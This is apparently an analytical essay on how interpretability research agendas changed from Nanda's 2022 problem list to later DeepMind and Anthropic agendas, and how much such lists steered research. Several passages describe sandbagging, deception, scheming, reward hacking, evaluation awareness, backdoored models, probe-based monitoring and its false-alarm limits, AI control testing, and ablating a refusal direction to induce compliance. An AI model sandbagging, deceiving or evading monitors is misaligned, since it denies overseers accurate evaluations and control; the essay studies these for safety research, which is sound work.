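| Automated circuit finding | Central | Central | Mentioned* | Absent |
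| Model diffing | Central | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned* |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned* |
| Written reasoning | Absent | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned |
| Deception | Absent | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned |
| Evaluation awareness | Absent | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned* |
| Monitoring | Absent | Central | Central | Central |

Deception was hard to code in the 2022 list. Someone could reasonably mark it as mentioned, because Nanda used it in his introduction to explain why interpretability matters, and he hoped that research on training would show whether deception develops suddenly or gradually. It is coded as absent because none of the 339 entries involves looking for deception, and the rule counts only research targets, not reasons for doing research.

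Evaluation awareness is marked "mentioned" for Anthropic in the table, although none of Lindsey's four directions is specifically about models recognising tests. Lindsey does want monitors to catch important things that a model represents but doesn't put into words, and a model that recognises a test without saying so is a clear case. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 produced some of the best evidence on evaluation awareness, but it doesn't count here because it is research rather than a recommendation. A stricter reader would mark the entry "absent", which would not change the overall pattern.

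Algorithmic tasks, factual recall and superposition disappear from the two company agendas, while written reasoning, deception, evaluation awareness and monitoring appear in every document after 2022. The 2025 review covers all 11 targets but makes only three central, as one might expect of a survey by 29 people. Lindsey describes a few broad directions, whereas Google DeepMind gives separate headings to more than a dozen research areas, so the single "central" in the Anthropic column doesn't show that its team cares less about deception than DeepMind's does.

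The choice of rows also exaggerates the contrast. Goal misgeneralisation, the CoinRun agent's problem, had its own subheading in the 2022 list and would count as central. If that row were added, the 2022 list would no longer have a blank for every dangerous behaviour, although only three entries would support the rating.

### Reasons, behaviours and tests of success

The motivation for the research shifted toward safety before the 2022 list, if it shifted at all. "Zoom In" did not discuss safety in 2020, but by 2022 Elhage and colleagues wanted to show that a model would never deliberately deceive people. Since then, researchers have become more modest about what interpretability can contribute. In his December 2025 talk, Nanda described the older aim as reverse engineering a model fully enough to be sure it contained no deception, and called this a narrow way for the work to help. Google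 DeepMind now expects interpretability to fill gaps in other safety research, for instance by showing researchers what a new safety technique did to a model.

The evidence that the behaviours recommended for study changed is much stronger. Only about 2% of the entries in the 2022 list dealt directly with safety. Sharkey and colleagues named about 17 behaviours, nearly all related to safety, but usually gave each only a clause. Google DeepMind explains why particular behaviours matter, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. A model that did this could lead its developers to underestimate its abilities and choose safeguards that are too weak, or could quietly do poor work on safety research. The team thinks methods that use a model's internals may detect or prevent sandbagging.

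The cases have also become more realistic. One of Nanda's 2022 examples was the CoinRun agent, which kept going to the end of the level after researchers moved the coin. In 2025 his team recommended studying models that cheat to earn their training reward, and it used language models to search transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's training for odd behaviour. In 2026 Lindsey wrote about cyber exploits against real people and systems.

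The test of success changed too, though more unevenly. In 2022 success mostly meant a correct explanation. About ten entries in the spreadsheet are about finding cases where existing techniques give the wrong answer, and another is about finding a quantitative way to confirm or disprove a proposed circuit. The 2025 review kept tests like these and added practical usefulness as the most demanding one. Google DeepMind made a measurable task the normal requirement for every project.

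That requirement isn't always about safety. The team would also count it as success if people outside interpretability used a method in a real product, even if it were unclear how this would make AGI safer. Other proxy tasks only test whether an explanation is right. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of the finding that a single direction is behind refusals in chat models. If this is correct, removing the direction should make a model comply with a harmful request. Researchers can run this test, which Nanda could have approved of in 2022.

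Google DeepMind cannot fully apply its own standard in at least one area, AI control, which studies how to get useful work out of a model that may be misaligned without letting it do serious harm. Researchers can test a set of safeguards by having a capable model try to get round them. But the Google DeepMind team says there is no robust way to measure, end to end, how much an interpretability technique adds to those safeguards. Lindsey commits Anthropic's team to less, but does want it to evaluate its monitors.

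The idea of practical tests also predates 2025. Räuker and colleagues asked for them in 2022, and Casper did in 2023. In 2025, a leading team of practitioners adopted this standard, which the team's critics had been recommending.

### Old methods with new purposes

Several tools that the 2022 list recommended for general research reappear later as safety tools. The clearest example is model diffing. Nanda suggested building a program that runs two models on the same text and finds the tokens where their predictions differ most, then a second program that compares their weights and activations. In a separate entry, he asked how the passages that most activate a neuron change after fine-tuning.

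Researchers later made very similar measurements for other reasons. Venhoff and Arcuschin also worked token by token, comparing a reasoning model with its base model to find where their predictions differed. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after fine-tuning, as the 2022 entry had suggested, but their models included some with backdoors. These examples show that the purpose of a comparison affects which models people choose. In 2022 any two models would do, whereas evaluating a safety technique requires one model trained with it and one trained without it. The examples don't show that the researchers got the idea from the list.

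The use of language models to explain other models changed in a similar way. One 2022 entry asked whether GPT-3 could work out what a neuron responds to from the passages that activate it most. Nanda rated this B, and gave a D to the more open-ended problem of finding any useful way for a language model to interpret another. The main attraction then was saving labour, since nobody could read the top passages for every neuron. By December 2025, Google DeepMind was recommending research on training models to take in activations and describe them in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built such a system, the natural language autoencoder, and used it in a safety audit before a model's release. The system still saves labour, but in the audit it was valuable because it could describe things the model had not written.

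Probes were less prominent in 2022. The spreadsheet lists them under techniques borrowed from non-mechanistic interpretability, as a way to check predictions from "Toy Models of Superposition". Other entries involve training probes to detect features such as Python code or how deeply brackets are nested. Google DeepMind now recommends probes as a way to monitor for scheming, deception and sabotage with little compute. It cites one group that improved probes for made-up facts by building a dataset for them, and reports that attention-based probes work particularly well on long texts.

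Monitoring is much harder for a probe than finding brackets. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 involves sabotage, and that a probe catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would probably flag the one that involves sabotage and about 1,000 harmless ones. That probe would be good enough for a researcher who only wanted to know whether the model represents sabotage, but a company would have to check about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. This is one reason to use probes only as a first layer of monitoring. It is also often unclear whether a model's output counts as deception, whereas open brackets can simply be counted. Google DeepMind calls an existing deception probe a nice proof of concept but warns that simple approaches have serious conceptual problems.

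The new purpose affects the choice of models, the data and the accuracy required, so these changes are more than a new label for old work. But someone who had learned from the 2022 list how to compare two models or train a probe would already have had many of the necessary skills. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes much the same argument about interpretability researchers in general.

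### Why did the advice change?

The simplest explanation is that models began to do the things researchers were worried about. A newcomer with GPT-2 Small in 2022 could not have studied evaluation awareness, because the model is far too weak to tell a test from real use. Nanda said in his talk that his team's 2025 work on it would not have been possible even a year earlier. Researchers had also become better at deliberately training faults into models for study. When today's models allow only very poor proxy tasks, the DeepMind team usually advises waiting for more capable models. By that reasoning, it was sensible to leave evaluation awareness off a list in 2022.

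This explains the behaviours well and applies to both companies. It doesn't explain why superposition disappeared from their agendas, since nobody had solved that problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still describes superposition as an obstacle to near-complete reverse engineering.

Disappointment with SAEs partly explains that gap. SAEs were the main attempt to undo superposition. Google DeepMind's team got disappointing results with them, so it decided to do less SAE research and to insist on proxy tasks.

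But disappointment with SAEs can't have directly turned anyone away from the 2022 list, because the list doesn't include them. The field first moved from neurons and small circuits to SAEs, which made up half of Apollo Research's ideas in July 2024, before DeepMind's team moved on from them. Disappointment also explains Anthropic's change less well, because Lindsey's case for it is mostly about new needs, such as investigating incidents and coping with models that do more of their thinking without writing it down. Those needs could lead a team to make the same decision even if it were satisfied with SAEs.

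Expectations about AGI probably made the change more urgent, although DeepMind's team would want frequent practical tests even if AGI were two decades away. The team's posts show that it thinks AGI may come soon, but they don't show that it expects AGI sooner than it did in 2022. Expecting AGI soon can explain why researchers would choose a monitor for next year's model over a long-term theory, but not why simple probes would be better than SAEs.

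A more sceptical explanation is that the documents have different readers. Nanda wrote the 2022 list for beginners, while DeepMind and Anthropic were writing about the work of professional teams that can examine their companies' newest models. Nanda could have written problems about acronyms and brackets for beginners and an agenda on scheming for professional teams without changing his opinions.

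This must explain some of the difference, but Apollo's list is good evidence that it can't explain all of it. Apollo is a safety organisation, yet only two of its 46 ideas mentioned a safety use, so advice to fairly experienced researchers was still mostly about methods in mid-2024. The difference between beginners and professionals has also narrowed. Google DeepMind points out that Cywiński and colleagues released their secret-keeping models for others to practise on, so a student can now work on extracting hidden knowledge without access to a company's unreleased systems.

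The new behaviour of models best explains the change in the topics the documents recommend, and disappointment with SAEs best explains DeepMind's new test of success. Both changes look larger than they are because the documents were written for different readers.

### How many people changed their minds?

The four documents are much less independent than they look in the table. Nanda wrote the 2022 list, co-wrote the 2025 review with 28 others and is the first author of DeepMind's main post. Two of that post's seven other authors, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, had also worked on the review. Chughtai was at Apollo Research when the review's preprint came out. Lindsey also worked on the review before writing Anthropic's update.

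The two companies are also connected through the research that the agendas rely on. Joshua Batson and Jeff Wu worked on the review with Lindsey and later wrote the paper on natural language autoencoders with him. Another of that paper's main authors, Subhash Kantamneni, had previously led the study that found simple methods could match SAEs, with Nanda and Josh Engels of DeepMind among his co-authors. The DeepMind team's favourite example of useful interpretability is the steering experiment by Lindsey's team. When the two companies reach similar conclusions, they are partly drawing on the same people and results.

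The overlap lets us compare recommendations from the same author over time. In 2022 Nanda recommended starting with toy models and GPT-2 Small, and by 2025 his team wanted an especially good justification for using them. He had also publicly withdrawn his recommendation of the older list. This is solid evidence that he changed his mind, even allowing for the different readers. But it concerns only one influential researcher, so it would be a mistake to count his three documents as three separate signs of a trend.

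The November 2026 review by Barez and colleagues is better evidence about the wider field because it comes from outside this group, sharing only two authors with the 2025 review. It puts evaluation first, which supports the claim that interest in practical tests had spread. But Barez and colleagues still see a place for full reverse engineering, so they don't endorse all of DeepMind's position.

Others disagree with the two companies more directly. Gao defended full reverse engineering within days of DeepMind's announcement, and ARC continues to work on its mathematical approach. Cammarata also describes the field's recent history differently. He says researchers began by studying neurons and circuits directly, then switched to extracting features because neurons looked too tangled to understand. He thinks the switch was a mistake. He considers the important choice to be between studying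 the network itself and studying a second model trained to imitate it, and either could serve a safety goal.

Anthropic writes on its interpretability team's page that it increasingly applies its methods to real models, and that this makes unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Together with DeepMind's posts, this is good evidence that two large, well-connected teams changed direction. In its December 2025 post, the DeepMind team also urges other researchers to do the same, which suggests it thought many of them had not.

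## How much did the lists steer research?

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's agendas mostly describe work the teams were already doing or had decided to do. It is harder to tell whether documents like these changed what anyone else worked on.

### What would count as influence?

A paper may address a listed problem without having been influenced by the list. Its authors may have started from the same earlier research as the list's author, or thought of the problem themselves. Coincidental matches are especially likely with Nanda's 2022 list because it is so broad. Six of its 339 entries leave readers to choose what to study. One of these, problem 2.13, covers any behaviour involving ordinary language that readers find for themselves, so almost any later paper on a circuit in a language model would match it.

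Suppose the list inspired 10 papers out of 100, and half of the other 90 matched an entry by coincidence. Then 55 papers would match, but the list would have inspired only 10 of them, or 18%.

Authors crediting the list would be better evidence. Their saying that they would have worked on something else without it would be stronger still, since people may credit a list that only confirmed a plan they already had. A missing credit is only weak evidence that the list had no influence, because researchers don't always mention the blog post that gave them an idea.

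### Who signed up for the 2022 problems?

In Kunvar's filterable version of the problem spreadsheet, only 12 of the 339 entries have a name, note or link to finished work. Five of those 12 have Kunvar's name.

That figure is too low. The original *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* has a name or link beside 28 of the first 98 problems, compared with seven in the filterable version. Some links also seem to have disappeared in copying. In *Card View for COP*, which shows the filterable version as cards, at least six problems have an "Existing Work" heading with nothing under it, and the original has a link for all six.

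If the filterable version missed entries at the same rate in the rest of the list, the total would be about 48 problems, or 14%. This is a rough guess, because the first 98 problems include many of the beginners' exercises.

Even the original is incomplete. People had to leave a comment and wait for a volunteer to approve it, and those who finished a project had little reason to come back. For the acronym problem, the original lists someone who signed up in July 2023 but not the paper that largely solved the problem the following year.

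It also includes work that the list may not have inspired. Twenty of the 28 problems have a link to a paper, post, notebook or code. Beside one, someone noted that a paper "may tackle" the problem, so they were matching existing research to the list. The names of people who signed up are better evidence of the list's influence, because those people must have seen it, though many may never have finished.

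The entries are concentrated on the easiest problems. Of the 13 problems that Nanda rated simply A, 11 have a name or link, compared with 17 of the other 85. Among the 11 problems that build on the Mary-and-John circuit, all three rated A have an entry in the original spreadsheet, and none of the eight harder ones does. This pattern is consistent with newcomers using the grades as Nanda intended, although people would finish more of the easy problems in any case.

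Some of them were students. One person planned to study how models close brackets, as a project for a course by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety. Another wanted to write a bachelor's thesis on Othello-GPT, a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Five people signed up after July 2024, when Nanda stopped recommending the list, and the last of them did so in May 2025.

Apollo Research's statement that the list had been very useful to newcomers supports the same conclusion. Apollo had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since it was explaining why the field needed a newer list. The list therefore probably influenced what some beginners practised on, but it is less clear whether it influenced published research.

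### Eight topics, checked for credit

Researchers later worked on many of the topics in the list. The table shows how strong the connection is for eight of them.

| Topic | Problem | Connection to the list | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-digit addition | 3.8 | The spreadsheet has a link; the paper credits a hackathon and an earlier post by Nanda | Credits Nanda, but not the list |
| Acronyms | 2.4 | The paper gives a different reason for choosing the task | Uncredited |
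| Successor heads | 2.2 | The spreadsheet has a link, as related work | No known credit |
| Copy suppression | 2.23 | The topics overlap | No known credit |
| Othello-GPT | 3.20, 3.30–3.33 | The problems extend existing research; a student signed up for one | Already under way |
| Automated circuit discovery | 6.47 | The entry asks people to build on existing work | Already under way |
| Neuron explanation by language models | 6.39 | No name or link in the spreadsheet | No recorded uptake |
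| Decision transformers | 8.8 | No name or link in the spreadsheet | No recorded uptake |

**Acronyms.** In the closest match, *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied three-letter acronyms in GPT-2 Small, the same task and model as in problem 2.4. They made up 800 names, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper", so that the model couldn't have memorised the acronyms.

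They found a circuit of eight attention heads. Four of these, which they call letter movers, contribute most to predicting all three letters, so the model doesn't need a separate head for each. As the model writes each letter, these heads attend to the first letter of the matching word and copy it. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the model did slightly better.

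They also studied how the heads find the right word. Every head gives some attention to the start of the text, usually less from later positions, so the amount roughly indicates a word's position. When the researchers swapped these amounts between the first and third words, the model tended to begin the acronym with the third word's letter.

Part of Nanda's problem remains because García-Carrasco and colleagues chose words that GPT-2 splits after the first letter, such as "Cane" ("C" and "ane"). The model never had to work out which letter a word begins with, as it might for "Ringmaster".

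The paper does not cite the list. García-Carrasco and colleagues say they chose the task mainly because it involves predicting three tokens in a row, whereas earlier circuit research had covered only single-token predictions. They may still have seen the list, but that gap in the research is enough to explain their choice.

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or one number into the next. Problem 2.2 is to work out how models continue sequences like these. The spreadsheet lists the paper as the continuation of an earlier post about how GPT-2 Small handles time. The researchers' stated aim, to find components that recur across large models, was broader than the problem. They reported that successor heads use similar internal features in models of different designs and sizes.

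In **copy suppression**, an attention head lowers the score of a word that the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the text. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains the main role of one such head across all the kinds of text GPT-2 Small was trained on. This overlaps with problem 2.23, which is to find out what some heads in the Mary-and-John circuit do in other text. The paper's conclusion mentions "open problems in ablation-based interpretability" (ablation means switching parts of a model off), but the phrase is too common to count as a reference to Nanda's list.

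Some problems on the list came from work already under way. Problem 6.47 asks people to build on Arthur Conmy's work on finding circuits automatically, so that project had begun before the list. Conmy and colleagues published a method in April 2023. The Othello-GPT problems also ask people to extend existing research. The list may have brought in more people, but it did not start either line of work.

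There is no recorded uptake of problem 6.39, on using GPT-3 to explain neurons, or problem 8.8, on decision transformers, which choose actions in a game or other task much as a language model chooses words. Later research on these topics wouldn't by itself show that the list had influence, since both were natural things to try. Nanda also did little to encourage work on decision transformers. In *200 COP in MI*, he called his views on reinforcement learning "fairly uninformed takes".

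### The nearest thing to a credited case

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), Quirke and Barez come closest to crediting the list. The original spreadsheet links to their work under problem 3.8, on adding and subtracting five-digit numbers. They do not mention the list, but they thank the organiser of an interpretability hackathon and cite a 2022 post by Nanda and Tom Lieberum. That post showed that a network learns each digit of a five-digit sum at a different time, but did not show how the network calculates them.

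Quirke and Barez trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on sums such as 54321 + 77779 = 132100. Training covered about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so the model could not have memorised most of the answers.

People usually add the units first so that they know what to carry. The network writes its answer from left to right, so it has to predict the highest digits first. Quirke and Barez worked out what any correct method must do in each column:

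- Add the two digits and keep only the last digit of the result.
- Check whether the two digits add up to at least ten, which produces a carry.
- Check whether they add up to exactly nine, because a carry from the right will then pass through to the next column.

They compared this with where the heads attended and what happened when they disabled each one. For the thousands digit of the answer, for example, the third head adds the thousands digits of the two numbers, the second checks whether the hundreds produce a carry or add up to nine, and the first checks whether the tens produce a carry. Disabling the third head raised the model's error on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

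The three heads can produce 10, 3 and 2 different results, which makes 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez think the MLP layer has memorised the right digit for each combination, but they did not test this.

The method uses only the two columns to the right of each digit, so it should fail on certain sums. In 445 + 555, the units produce a carry, and the tens and hundreds each add up to nine, so the carry should pass through both columns to give 1,000. But the network doesn't use the units to compute the thousands digit, so it misses the carry and outputs 0 instead of 1. The other digits are correctly 0, so the answer comes out as 0.

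Tests confirmed that the model did badly on sums like this, even though the researchers had added more of them to its training data. It could do easier sums, such as 45 + 55. A second model, trained with a different starting point and training algorithm, had the same weakness.

An explanation that predicts a specific failure is good evidence by the standards of the 2022 list. This explanation also partly answers another of Nanda's questions, why the network learns each digit in a separate jump. The network calculates the digits largely independently, and it has to learn to add two digits before information about carries is useful.

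The connection to the list is indirect, since Nanda's earlier post could have led to both the listed problem and the paper. The spreadsheet also lists the paper under problem 2.37, on how larger language models add two-digit numbers, but the paper studies a tiny network trained only on addition, which can't settle that question.

The next paper shows how quickly follow-up questions can come from a project itself. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) examined 46 models and found that the accurate ones share the same basic circuit. In some of these, they confirmed how the model handles carries that pass through several columns. Problem 3.8 also includes subtraction, but the first paper had already suggested it as the natural next step.

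### Did sparse autoencoders come from an agenda?

SAEs are a useful test of the 2022 list's influence because the list did not discuss them and they soon became very popular. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a survey of AI safety research, sorts papers by research agenda. In December 2025 it listed 44 papers under sparse coding, the approach behind SAEs. It listed 12 on tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, three on causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, and three on pragmatic interpretability.

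Anthropic's agenda on superposition is the obvious source of the work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), since it suggested, among other things, separating a model's features after training. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published SAE results in 2023.

But the agenda only partly explains what followed, because it put more emphasis on changing how models are trained. A group outside Anthropic, including Hoagy Cunningham, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey, also published results with SAEs that year. Researchers often credit both groups, as Aghzal and colleagues do. Cunningham later co-wrote Anthropic's 2024 paper on applying SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet. It seems that the agenda drew attention to the problem and the early results persuaded people to adopt SAEs.

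The public list partly overlapped with the agenda. Problem 4.45 is to pick an open problem from the end of "Toy Models of Superposition", so a newcomer who took it on would have been choosing from Anthropic's questions.

A team almost certainly follows its own agenda more closely than it follows a public list, but this isn't strong evidence that the agenda influenced its research, because the same people write the agenda and do the work. Anthropic's researchers would probably have studied superposition even if they had never published their reasons.

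The comparison is less clear for outsiders. Anthropic published experiments along with its questions, so others had results to build on, whereas Nanda's list mostly offered questions and advice. By April 2024 Nanda's own team was working mainly on SAEs, so even he had followed the new results instead of his earlier list.

The three papers on pragmatic interpretability appeared in the same month as DeepMind's agenda, so they serve as a baseline for measuring its influence. If the number of such papers grows, that will be weak evidence that others followed DeepMind's advice, because researchers were using probes and steering on safety problems before the approach had a name. Some of the growth could be the same kind of work under a new name.

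### Who uses the 2025 review, and for what?

Citations are a poor measure of the 2025 review's influence because it covers so much of the field. A better test is whether a paper could have cited a different survey with no change to the research. The answer varies across four later papers, which are too few to show what is typical.

The clearest case of researchers working on problems from a list is a philosophy paper. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say they drew on the review to choose three open problems: how to split a network into parts, what features are, and how to detect deception from a model's internals.

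On the first point, Williams and colleagues question an assumption in the review. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints", which suggests that each network has one natural set of parts. Williams and colleagues reply that scientists rarely find a single correct level of description. A biologist may study an organ, a cell or an ion channel, depending on the question.

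How to interpret feature splitting in larger SAEs depends on whether a network has only one true set of features. If it does, a smaller SAE and a larger one that splits its features can't both be right. If it doesn't, a feature for mathematics and a narrower one for topology could both be correct, and researchers should choose whichever is more useful for prediction or control.

On the second problem, they point out that researchers use "feature" for both something inside the model, such as a direction in its activations, and what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The two meanings lead to different questions. One researcher might ask whether a model represents its user's age, and another might ask where in the model this happens.

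Experiments alone can't settle every question about deception. Researchers first have to decide what counts as lying and whether today's models have the kinds of internal state that lying requires.

This paper explicitly credits the review, but the review influenced its choice of examples more than its choice of subject. Most of its authors work at a centre for the philosophy of AI and wanted to show that philosophy could help the field. They could have used other problems to show this.

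By contrast, Aghzal and colleagues' study of web agents mentions the review in one background sentence, as a catalogue of problems that limit the field's usefulness. The topic came more directly from earlier work by Aghzal and others, which found that even the most capable models invent page elements. The team could have run the same experiments and cited another survey.

Their results are still relevant to problems in the review. Sharkey and colleagues list several difficulties with finding circuits, and the web-agent study found another in a realistic setting. The information the agent relied on came from different places in different cases. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value earlier, so it could recover it from its history even when the researchers corrupted the list of available actions. A paper can therefore make progress on a listed problem while citing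 the list only in passing.

Mor Geva, who co-wrote the study, had also worked on the review. Any influence may have come through her own knowledge of the field rather than the published review, and we can't tell the two apart from a citation.

The other two papers are weaker evidence. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, divide reverse engineering into the same three steps as the review, but only to introduce an overview of existing methods. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) lists the review among its references and asks whether causal abstraction is enough for mechanistic interpretability. The review raises a similar question about how to test explanations, but this overlap and the reference don't show that the review led to the paper.

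### Money, mentors and tools

Documents may matter less than the people who decide what others can work on, such as funders. Schmidt Sciences paid for the 2025 review, so it could have influenced the review before the review could influence any grants. Good evidence of the review's effect would be a later call for proposals that named particular problems from it, followed by projects that researchers would not have done without the money. A general call for interpretability research would show only that funders were interested in the field.

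Hiring is also limited evidence of an agenda's influence. When Google DeepMind recruits people for applied interpretability, its agenda can determine what they work on. This shows that the company is carrying out its own plan, but not that anyone else found the plan persuasive.

Mentoring influences newcomers more directly, because a mentor can suggest a project, explain why it matters and notice when it is going wrong. The DeepMind team supervised Venhoff and Arcuschin's work on model diffing and Casademunt and Juang's work on training, and both topics later became part of its agenda. These projects may therefore have influenced the agenda as well as reflecting the team's interests.

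Trainees can also influence the organisation. One Anthropic fellow invented the original version of natural language autoencoders, and Shone and Dunlap returned to studying single neurons in the same programme. Neither project would have been an obvious choice for fellows who were simply carrying out their hosts' published priorities.

Hackathons and courses helped people get started. Apart Research, which runs hackathons, supported Quirke and Barez's work on addition. The spreadsheet also links to hackathon work on continuing sequences, which its author called "rushed and crude" but hoped to improve. Events give people a deadline and collaborators, so they may do more than a list can to turn a listed problem into a project.

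Software left clearer evidence of influence than the 2022 list did. Nanda originally developed TransformerLens, a free library that lets researchers record and change a model's activations as it runs, and Sawant and Krejčí still described it as a key practical tool in 2026. García-Carrasco and colleagues used it to study acronyms, and Quirke and Barez used it to study addition. Both papers name the library, but neither cites the list. This is partly because researchers normally report their software but not where their ideas came from. The library also made small models such as GPT-2 Small much easier to study, which would have encouraged the kind of work on the list even among people who had never read it.

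The overlap among authors also goes back well before the 2025 review. Conmy co-wrote the paper on the Mary-and-John circuit, and the 2022 list included extensions of his next project among its open problems. He then worked on successor heads with three researchers at Cambridge. When a topic appears in a list and later in a paper, it may be because the same small group was already working on it.
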